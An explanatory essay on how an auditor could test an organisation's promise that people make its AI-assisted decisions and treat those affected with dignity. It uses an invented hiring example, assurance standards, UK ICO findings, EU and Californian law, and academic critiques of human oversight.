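# Auditing an Organisation's Promise to Protect Human Judgement and Dignity When It Uses AI

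## What it takes to audit a promise

Employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and benefit agencies use AI systems to help make people-facing decisions, which are decisions about an identifiable person, such as who gets an interview or a loan. Many of these organisations also promise, in public or in an internal policy, that people will stay in charge and that the organisation will respect the dignity of those affected. An audit, in which someone other than those who did the work systematically examines evidence against stated criteria, is one way to find out whether an organisation keeps this commitment. The auditor examines the conduct of the organisation that uses the AI system in its decisions (the deployer), rather than the company that built it (the provider), because the deployer made the promise.

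Most of the method comes from accountancy. Accountants have for years given opinions on matters other than accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a code of behaviour. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the general international standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard predates the present generation of AI but remains in force. The IAASB (2026) has made narrow amendments about outside experts, which apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

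### An employer with 10,000 applicants

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year. Applicants answer written questions online, and an AI tool scores each set of answers red, amber or green. In a typical year, 6,000 applicants are scored red, 3,000 amber and 1,000 green. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard, where they can open the answers before clicking to reject or advance each applicant. The employer promises on its careers page that "A person makes every decision and every applicant is treated with dignity."

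The employer and its numbers are invented, but the arrangement is common. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study of a tool with the same three colours. The manager who used it had been taught that all the scores needed review, but looked at green candidates first, reviewed some of the amber ones, and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button.

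The manager in that story is a reviewer, someone in the organisation who checks or decides on the AI's output, and the applicants are the affected persons. An override is a reviewer's change or rejection of an AI output, such as advancing an applicant the tool scored red. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. In its extreme form, it leads to rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve outputs without considering whether they are right.

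A deployer can be sincere about its commitment and mistaken about its own practice. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the same report, the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025 that it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools. Most thought the rules on solely automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. After 16 virtual meetings, 21 exchanges of correspondence and a reading of the employers' documents, the ICO judged that 16 of the 37 were probably making decisions about candidates with no meaningful human involvement. Because the ICO selected likely users, partly through customer stories on providers' websites, the proportion is weak evidence about employers in general. The mistake may also be expensive. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats the report as a strong signal that enforcement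 may follow.

### From the promise to claims

An auditor could not check the promise on the careers page, even with more data, because its wording is too vague. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests a test for laws and regulations that may have this problem, which is to ask whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. The same test works on a promise. The employer's log shows 10,000 clicks by hiring managers, so the employer reports that a person made 100 per cent of the decisions. A sceptic counts only the cases in which a manager opened the answers first, which are all 1,000 greens, 1,500 ambers and 300 reds, and reports 28 per cent. Both figures are accurate, and the promise gives no ground for preferring either.

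The promise has smaller gaps too. It sets no period for "every decision" and leaves unclear what counts as a decision, since the tool arguably settles a good deal by sorting the dashboard before any manager sees it. An auditor also has no number for "treated with dignity", not even a disputed one.

What the auditor needs is a set of claims: statements drawn from the commitment that are precise enough to be found true or false. ICAEW's remedy for a vague law is a "basis of preparation", in which management explains how it has applied the rule to its own organisation and why. Our employer might write one containing these five claims, all covering 1 January to 31 December:

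1. A reviewer opened each applicant's answers before rejecting or advancing that applicant.
2. Every reviewer had the authority to override any score without asking a superior, and had completed training on the tool's known errors.
3. When the employer tested reviewers with cases that the tool had scored wrongly, they corrected at least 80 per cent.
4. The employer told all applicants beforehand that an AI tool would score their answers, and gave each rejected applicant a reason drawn from that person's own application.
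5. Each applicant who asked for a second look received one within 20 working days, from a reviewer who had not made the first decision.

The first three claims spell out "a person makes every decision", and the last two try to capture part of "dignity". Some of the claims can be true while others are false. For example, if reviewers open all 10,000 sets of answers but still follow the tool every time, claim 1 is true and claim 3 is very probably false.

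An audit moves from commitment to claim, criterion, evidence and conclusion. The criterion is the benchmark against which the auditor judges the claim. For claim 1, it must define "opened", for example as having the full answers on the reviewer's screen before the time stamp of the decision, and set how many exceptions the auditor will tolerate. The evidence might be the system's log, together with checks that the log is accurate. The conclusion is the auditor's statement on whether the claim held over the year. This process usually fails at the criterion. If the employer's technical staff quietly define "opened" as "clicked reject or advance", the auditor can collect flawless evidence and still reach a conclusion that doesn't show whether the employer kept its promise.

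The 80 per cent and the 20 days are choices that nobody can deduce from the careers page, and an employer that chose 30 per cent would find claim 3 much easier to satisfy. Readers need to see the chosen figures to judge them for themselves. This is one reason the IAASB makes it a precondition of the work that the criteria be available to the intended users, the people expected to rely on the auditor's report. Here those are presumably applicants and their representatives, as well as the employer's board.

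Dividing a promise into claims also leaves part of it out. None of the five claims, for instance, covers whether the tool's questions are demeaning. The IAASB allows an auditor to report on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the auditor may then need to state in the report that it does not cover the whole subject. The IAASB also advises the auditor to consider whether the client has left out parts with less favourable results. An employer would be doing this if it commissioned an audit only of how it treats its green applicants, and on the ICO's evidence it would probably get a good report.

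### The word "dignity" against the five marks

The standard gives five characteristics that suitable criteria must have. The phrase "every applicant is treated with dignity" has some of them and lacks others for different reasons, so it is worth checking against each one separately.

A criterion is relevant if it leads to information that helps the intended users make decisions. Dignity is reasonably relevant, because applicants care how an employer will treat them, and some would apply elsewhere if they knew.

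A criterion is complete if it omits no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. The word "dignity" on its own meets this test, but only because it doesn't specify any factors. Claims 4 and 5 are specific enough to check, but a critic can fairly reply that they are incomplete, because an applicant might receive a reason and a second look and still have been treated with contempt.

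The word "dignity" clearly fails the test of reliability, which is that different auditors in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. If the employer sends a courteous rejection two minutes after an applicant submits, one auditor might see promptness and good manners, while another might see proof that nobody read the application. Neither has made an error that a colleague could point out. "Dignity" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as the IAASB's own example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results.

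Neutrality means freedom from bias. Bias can enter when someone defines an undefined word, which has to happen before the audit can start. A deployer that writes the definition alone has an incentive to base it on what it already does well, such as sending polite emails. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the party commissioning the work to acknowledge that criteria designed for a single engagement are suitable. In a hiring audit, acknowledgement by the commissioning party is weak protection, since that party is normally the employer. Agreement from a trade union or an applicants' group would be worth more.

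The result is less clear-cut for understandability. Every applicant understands the word "dignity" in the everyday sense, but ICAEW explains this characteristic as meaning that conclusions should not be open to significantly different interpretations. By that measure, the word fails much as it did on reliability.

The IAASB also excludes "vague descriptions of expectations or judgments of an individual's experiences" as criteria. I think an audit of a promise about dignity can still use applicants' experiences as evidence, because the rule concerns only the benchmark against which the auditor measures the promise. "Applicants felt respected" would not qualify as a criterion, but "at least 80 per cent of rejected applicants in a random survey said they understood the reason given" could.

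Under the standard, a criterion that is unsuitable for a thorough engagement is equally unsuitable for a lighter one, so the auditor cannot get around an unsuitable criterion by promising less assurance. Borrowing an official text does not necessarily help either. The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, and UK law now refers to "meaningful human involvement", but a deployer would still have to say what that means on its own dashboard. ICAEW similarly says that someone must first convert ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, into specific control objectives for the organisation.

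### Enough evidence, and the right kind

Once the criteria are settled, the auditor needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The IAASB divides appropriateness into relevance and reliability. The employer's 10,000 logged clicks are plentiful and may be a perfectly reliable record of clicking, but they are barely relevant to whether anyone considered the applications, so more of them would not help.

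Once the evidence is of the right kind, the auditor also needs enough of it. Suppose reviewers rejected 300 of the 6,000 red applicants unread, or 5 per cent, and the auditor has a reliable but costly way of identifying such cases. A random sample of 60 red files will contain none of them with probability 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. If only 120 files went unread, or 2 per cent, the same sample will miss them all about 30 per cent of the time. A clean sample of 60 is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread neglect but poor evidence that the promise holds for "every" applicant, which a single unread file is enough to refute. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of financial controls, contains a milder version of this asymmetry. It notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective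 than that it is effective. It also allows a control to count as effective despite some deviations, which is why the criterion for claim 1 needs a stated tolerance.

The PCAOB also ranks the auditor's tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control works. For example, employers told the ICO that they required managers to review the scores, but what the ICO saw suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of lower-scoring candidates.

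Re-performance, at the top of the ranking, works less well for auditing human judgement. When an auditor re-performs a bank reconciliation, the figures either agree or they don't. When an auditor's expert re-reads a red application and also rejects it, the original reviewer may have read it carefully or never looked, because the tool may have been right. Only cases the tool got wrong can distinguish a careful reviewer from one who never looked, which is the reasoning behind claim 3.

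### Design, operation and time

Auditors ask whether a safeguard would work if people carried it out as written, which is called design effectiveness, and whether it did work over a stated period, which is called operating effectiveness. For both, the PCAOB requires the person performing the control to have the necessary authority and competence, a condition that suits AI review well.

In the ICO's case study, the training told the manager to review all the scores, so the failure was in operation. But an auditor should be slow to accept a design just because it includes the right instructions. If our employer allots 200 hours of managers' time a year to reviewing 10,000 applications, each one gets 72 seconds. If reading the answers takes five minutes per application, the full job needs about 833 hours. The auditor can find that flaw by calculation before examining any decisions, and it would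 be unfair to record it as carelessness by the managers.

Reports on controls at outsourced service companies already distinguish between how controls are designed and whether they work. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the national edition of the international standard ISAE 3402, a type 1 report covers the description and design of controls at a specified date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, and must describe the auditor's tests and their results. ISAE 3402 itself deals with controls relevant to financial reporting, but the distinction would still be useful in a hiring audit. An employer could obtain the equivalent of a type 1 report on the day it finished its training slides, and an applicant who read "independently assessed" on the careers page would not know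 that nobody had examined a hiring decision.

Even a full-year report covers only that year. The IAASB states that a conclusion about a process ordinarily gives no assurance that the process will continue to work in the same way. This is a serious limitation for a tool that the provider may update the following January.

### How sure the auditor is

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers, and the standard recognises two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as that the employer's statement that reviewers opened every application is fairly stated "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a negative conclusion, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the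 statement is materially wrong. Neither level provides certainty, and the IAASB says that auditors cannot ordinarily express the level of assurance as a number.

The two sentences sound much alike to a casual reader, but the work behind them can differ a great deal. In a limited engagement, the auditor may rely more on questioning staff and on broad trends in the data, and may test few controls or none. That is a sensible way to save effort on most subjects. For human review of AI, however, it means relying on managers' own accounts of what they do, which is where the ICO found the largest gap between belief and practice. An auditor who finds signs of a material misstatement must still investigate further, but will find fewer of them by mostly asking questions.

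The IAASB permits separate conclusions on separate aspects, so in one engagement the employer could seek reasonable assurance on claim 5, where the requests and replies are all on file, and limited assurance on claim 2. If the employer restricts access so much that the auditor expects to be unable to reach any conclusion, the auditor should normally refuse the engagement.

### Things that resemble an audit

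*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as systematic, independent and based on evidence. Independence comes in degrees. An organisation's own audit team will often have better access than an outsider, but the paper reports that external stakeholders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation.

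In a self-assessment, the people responsible for the work judge it themselves. Most of the 37 employers had in effect done this when they concluded that their tools only supported decisions.

In an impact assessment, written before or during a project, the deployer sets out what could go wrong for the people affected and what it plans to do about it. Employers included data protection impact assessments among the papers they gave the ICO. A good assessment states the intended safeguards, so an auditor can use it as evidence of their design, but not as evidence that anyone followed the plan.

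Certification is a statement that a product, a person or an organisation meets a standard. It may well rest on an audit, so it matters what the certifier examined and against which standard. The EU AI Act, for example, provides for a conformity assessment of high-risk systems, and in some cases an outside body carries it out by examining the technical documentation and the procedures behind the system. The resulting mark applies to the system, so our employer could buy a tool that passed the assessment and still reject 5,700 red applicants unread.

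The ICO's own exercise is not an audit by these standards either. *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the ICO's report, states that the findings come from voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". The ICO did audit several providers and developers of recruitment tools in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). Those audits examined the companies that build the tools, but an auditor has to go to the deployer to find out whether a hiring manager opens the red files.

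## When human involvement in a decision is meaningful

A person can take part in a decision without affecting it. The employer's first three claims try to rule this out by covering whether reviewers opened the answers, had authority and training, and corrected the tool's mistakes. Regulators call participation that counts "meaningful human involvement", but the phrase is nearly as open to interpretation as "dignity" until somebody breaks it into parts.

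Six conditions cover most of what regulators and researchers ask for. A reviewer needs information about the case, the competence to understand it, enough time, the authority to depart from the AI's output, a view independent of that output, and real influence on the result. It helps to assess these conditions separately, because any one can be missing when the others are met, and an auditor would look for each failure in a different place.

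### Six ways to fail

The cases that follow are fictional, and in each of them only one condition fails.

A bank's loan officer sees an applicant's AI credit score, income and payment history. The applicant has also uploaded a letter explaining that they missed three payments while in hospital, but the officer's screen does not show attachments. She is experienced, has enough time and is free to approve the loan, but however careful she is, she cannot take the hospital stay into account because she does not know about it.

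A reviewer needs to know enough about the subject of a decision to judge whether it is right. Suppose a health insurer asks a claims handler to check the AI's refusals of spinal surgery. He has the surgeon's notes, an hour for each claim and full power to pay. But he has no clinical training, so he cannot tell from the notes whether the operation was necessary, and a course on the software would not help him much. Reviewers also need to understand the tool itself. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), calls for reviewers with the training and qualifications to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

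Lack of time alone could prevent human involvement from being meaningful at the employer with 10,000 applicants. Its managers may be able to see every answer and override any score, but in their 200 hours a year they can properly read only 2,400 of the applications.

Another lender gives its officers the whole file and a working override button, but every override lowers the officer's quarterly rating. If an officer pressed the button, the customer would get the loan, so she has real influence, but her authority is only nominal because the lender punishes her for using it. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to have the authority to override and to be confident that nobody would penalise them for it.

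A lack of independence is harder to see. Suppose a social worker decides how many hours of home care an elderly man will get. When she opens his file, the AI's recommendation of 12 hours is at the top of the screen. She reads everything, thinks it over and awards 13. If she had read the file before seeing the number, she would have awarded 20. She didn't rubber-stamp the recommendation, and she would sincerely say that the decision was her own. An independent reviewer forms a view that the tool's number has not shaped, even if she ends up agreeing with it. One way to protect that independence is to have reviewers write down a provisional answer before the software shows its recommendation.

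A reviewer may have too little influence because the review comes too late. For example, a benefits agency's software might stop a claimant's payments on Monday, and an officer might review the case on Thursday with all the papers and the power to restart the payments. But her decision would affect only the following month, and the claimant's rent was due on Tuesday. Under the ICO's draft, human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it.

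In practice, a rushed reviewer will probably rely more on the score, so too little time also makes the reviewer less independent. Even a reviewer who meets all six conditions may not take the opportunity to judge the case.

The employer's five claims do not fully cover the conditions. Claim 2 covers authority and part of competence, and claim 1 covers part of information. None covers time. None directly covers a manager who reads every answer with the red label already in view, although the test in claim 3 might detect the effects. The employer would need at least one more claim, for example that it gave managers an average of five minutes for each application.

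### What the law counts as meaningful

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the rule took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A does not define "meaningful", but it requires the organisation to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO says this matters because profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome. The ICO counts fit scores as profiling, so a hiring tool that scores applicants needs particularly close review.

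The ICO's draft adds five criteria to the definition. The reviewer should assess the decision at a stage when the assessment can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have suitable training, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. Reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are therefore not enough, because they leave the other decisions without human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since it happens long before any particular applicant appears, and neither does entering the data.

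For recruitment, the ICO's "critical question" is whether a human can exercise real influence, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision, or whether people simply apply the system's result without considering if it was appropriate. Many reviewers fit both descriptions. The manager who glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them had their answers available and may well have had the authority to advance them. The ICO still classes those rejections as solely automated, so the classification depends on what the reviewer actually did. In audit terms, a safeguard that is well designed but fails in operation does not take a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

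Failing this test is not in itself illegal in the UK. Erskine-Fox describes the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An employer may let a tool reject people if it gives them information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Our employer could comply with Article 22A and still break the promise that "a person makes every decision", so a legal opinion confirming compliance would not show an auditor that the promise had been kept.

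The ICO's guidance was not yet final in mid-November 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still calls it "forthcoming", and the ICO's timetable gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO issued the draft on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. The firm sees more emphasis in the draft than before on the reviewer's own capacity. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that another law firm, Burges Salmon (2026), dates to 12 May. Auditors who take criteria from the draft should state which version they used.

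In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR still gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. The EU Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had produced a score and a bank had refused a loan, so SCHUFA could say that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

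That ruling focuses on how much the score influences the outcome rather than on the manager's click. If managers at a company in the EU reject nearly everyone the tool marks red, the scoring may itself be the decision, and if the provider runs the tool, the provider may have made that decision. The court did not say how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. The ruling does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

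The Dutch regulator's recent fine against Uber, which Uber has appealed, is little help with such borderline cases. The fine rests partly on Article 22, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review at all, so nobody had to decide whether a token review would have been enough.

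The EU AI Act applies earlier in the process. Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. A separate article obliges deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will mostly test a system's design. A hiring manager could still ignore a dashboard's warning about automation bias and its prominent override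 button.

California's privacy regulations give the most compact definition. Human involvement counts only if a person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A business that uses the technology to make a significant decision without such involvement, such as one about a job or a loan, must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

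A manager who only glances at a red label has analysed nothing, so the review fails the UK test and would fail the Californian one. It would probably fail Article 22 of the GDPR too. Article 14 of the AI Act might not be breached, since the tool itself could be easy to oversee. None of the four rules sets a minimum time for a review, although a reviewer without enough time can hardly meet the other conditions. The auditor will have to set a minimum some other way, such as by timing people who read the files properly.

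### What employers told the ICO

The ICO's recruitment study is the best recent evidence on how these tests work in practice. Most of the employers argued that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers selected the candidates by hand. The ICO replied that the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers did not intervene at all for some lower-scoring candidates.

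So in one hiring round, a manager can weigh up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected on the score alone. An average over the whole process would hide this difference. In the invented example, managers left 7,200 sets of answers unopened, and the ICO would probably regard all of those decisions as solely automated. Mistakes in these decisions are also the least likely to be noticed, because the employer never meets the people it rejected.

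The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and responses, can consult CVs and other material, and then decides on each candidate. It accepts that this involvement is meaningful. It also acknowledges that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour, so reviewing every candidate this way is expensive. An employer that wants the full saving can choose automated decisions with safeguards, but it should then stop promising that a person makes every decision.

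In its *Key findings* chapter, the ICO calls the study's results a snapshot. The regulator looked at organisational processes, not outcomes, so the study cannot show whether any rejected candidate deserved an interview. The ICO concluded cautiously that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted by the legal directory Chambers. It also cites a supporting survey in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely, though the survey came from Zinc, which sells background checks.

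Organisations' own accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking. It also reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. That inference is weak, since the ICO's own recruitment study found that employers used this label for decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved.

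### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Even an honest employer that met all six conditions would face a deeper objection. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that they do more harm than their authors realise. The argument runs as follows:

1. These policies depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, for instance by noticing and correcting its mistakes.
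2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
4. They nevertheless make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as a sufficient reason to permit an algorithm. An agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain democratic approval.

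The first premise, an interpretation of policy documents, seems fair. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's description of it as "an uninterrogated assumption" in *Humanwashing*. The premise also fits the legal tests above, which list what a reviewer should have and do but do not require anyone to measure whether the review catches errors.

The argument depends most on the second premise, but "cannot do this reliably" is compatible with doing it sometimes. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Even so, if a tool alone is right 80 per cent of the time, a manager alone 90 per cent, and the two together 87 per cent, applicants are better off with the pair than with the tool alone. General results like these are a reason to doubt any deployer's promise, but they can't replace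 a test of that deployer's own reviewers.

If the second premise holds, the third more or less follows, at least for policies meant to prevent errors. The fourth, a claim about how institutions behave, is harder to prove. The ICO's findings give it some support from outside government. Employers concluded from the manager's click that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them, so the rejected candidates may have had neither a real reviewer nor the legal safeguards for automated decisions. This is very close to the loophole Green describes, even if the employers did not intend it.

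Green's conclusion is about governments, and a private employer has no legislature to approve its hiring software. But the demand for evidence is easy to apply to employers too. Before adopting the tool, and again each year, an employer could show that its managers catch a stated share of the tool's errors. Applied this way, Green's conclusion gives auditors a reason to insist on claim 3 and to put less weight on claims about access and training.

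### People in other roles

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price complicate the first premise in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) by pointing out that organisations put people into automated systems for many reasons besides correcting errors. A person may be there to justify a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down, or help the affected person deal with the system. Someone may also be there for the sake of the affected person's dignity, on the view that it is wrong to leave certain decisions to a machine, however accurate it is.

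This limits Green's argument, because a reviewer who is poor at finding errors might still be good at some of these other jobs. A benefits officer who rarely spots a miscalculation can still explain a refusal to a distressed claimant and find the right appeal form. But a deployer can't rely on this defence if it has never said which job its reviewers do. An applicant who reads "a person makes every decision" will probably expect someone to notice if the software gets it wrong, and an employer can't meet that expectation by showing that its managers are courteous. Assigning reviewers responsibility is especially awkward, since a manager with 72 seconds per application may take the blame for errors that nobody could have found in that time.

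The employer's basis of preparation should therefore state what role the human has in the decision. If that role is to correct errors, an auditor can test it with known errors, and if it is to explain decisions, the auditor can ask the people affected what they understood.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), largely accepts Green's second premise but responds to it differently. Because reviewers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, he proposes designing the institution on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, much as democracies do with officials. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, making some decisions collectively, and giving others the power to hold overseers to account. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, describes this as a shift of attention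 from the individual reviewer to the surrounding institution, whose incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial.

Collective decisions help only if the reviewers check independently of one another. Suppose one reviewer catches 40 per cent of a tool's errors. An equally good second reviewer, working separately, would catch 40 per cent of the rest, raising the total to 64 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and goes along with it, the total stays at 40 per cent and the employer has paid for two reviews. Two people looking at the same red label will probably catch somewhere between 40 and 64 per cent. Few employers that bought a tool to save time will want to pay for additional independent checks.

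Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight also depends on relationships, including among reviewers, between reviewers and developers, and between reviewers and the people they decide about. A score that looks certain may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for advice, and over time the professional may lose the practice that good review requires. The paper is an opinion piece with no data on hiring or benefits, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests a modest change to the arithmetic above, letting reviewers record separate views first and talk to each other afterwards.

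Crootof and her co-authors show that some oversight serves purposes Green's argument does not address, and Laux offers a way to make its second premise less true in a given institution. Neither reply defeats the argument, and under both the deployer still has to show that its own arrangement works.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues define "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of language about human involvement to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They mainly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". A remotely operated robot has a real loop, because the operator receives information and sends instructions back. But when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person only receives information, and nobody normally expects them to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase blurs this difference between control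 and information, and that deployed decision systems contain no such control loop.

They also point out that if legal protections apply only when a decision is solely automated, an organisation has an incentive to say that a human is involved without giving further details. But they overstate the consequence when they suggest that people lose all GDPR protection once a human takes part. The general duties of fairness and transparency still apply, as does the right of access to personal data.

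The paper advises readers to ask what effect the human has on a decision and what the evidence for it is. It says that a human with no evident effect is probably a sign of humanwashing. The question is useful, but that conclusion is too quick, because even a conscientious reviewer has little visible effect when the tool is nearly always right. The comparison with greenwashing also suggests deliberate deception, but the paper offers no evidence of this for particular deployers. Most of the employers in the ICO's findings seem to have believed what they said. An auditor doesn't need to establish motive, because the promise is broken either way.

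Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a similar criticism in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry with ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee finds that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should have enough information and independence to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds from engineering that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

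The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned with the person affected by a decision as well as the reviewer. It heard that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, which makes it hard to challenge a decision. It recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the recommendations include a duty on organisations to state when they are using AI with significant effects on people, and to explain fully what it is for. The committee also thinks that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. That is a fair point about who should be liable for a bad tool, but it doesn't excuse a deployer from a promise it chose to make about its own staff.

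The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments, so the committee's wording has no legal force. A deployer could still adopt the wording as a criterion. It would be stricter than the ICO's draft in one respect, because the draft's five criteria do not expressly require the reviewer to form a view independently of the score.

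## What dignity requires of a decision process

A manager who meets all six conditions for meaningful involvement helps keep the first half of the employer's promise, that a person makes every decision. The second half, that "every applicant is treated with dignity", needs separate analysis because even a careful reviewer can reject someone without giving reasons and ignore their reply.

Official texts give auditors limited help in working out what dignity requires. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution saying that human dignity and agency should remain central to AI, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (2026). The resolution also calls for transparency, meaningful oversight and effective remedies. An auditor could check for all three and might still not know what dignity adds to them.

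### Worth, status and felt respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* lists poise, integrity and noble rank among the word's meanings. Three notions matter most for decisions about people: a worth every person has, a status institutions owe to everyone, and the experience of being respected.

The idea of worth usually comes with Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat a person merely as a means. *Never Merely as a Means* stresses the word "merely". An employer uses applicants to fill a vacancy and applicants use the employer to earn a salary, but neither side does anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about what turns use into mere use. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, describes two answers. Peter Schaber asks whether the person could reasonably consent to the treatment, while Christine Korsgaard asks whether the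 person has any chance to choose, which coercion and deception take away.

Our employer may fail Korsgaard's test regardless of how its tool works. Applicants wrote their answers believing that a person would decide, and managers left 7,200 sets of answers unopened. If the employer knew this, it deceived those applicants into writing answers that no manager would read. It deceived nobody if it sincerely believed its promise, but it loses that excuse once an auditor has reported the figure.

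Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, starts from law rather than moral philosophy. Dignity used to mean the rank of a king or a bishop, and in Waldron's account modern law keeps the high rank but gives it to everyone. Such a rank consists largely of what others owe the person who holds it. Courts, for example, owe people a hearing in which both sides present evidence and the tribunal must answer their arguments in its reasons. Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person, unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, means "paying attention to a point of view".

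Waldron's idea concerns courts, so applying it to hiring needs a further argument. Orwat reports the view of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that a private company's duties can approach those of the state if the company is dominant enough, which partly supports the extension. Most employers are far less dominant than that, but ours chose to make a promise about dignity, so applicants can reasonably expect a hearing of some kind.

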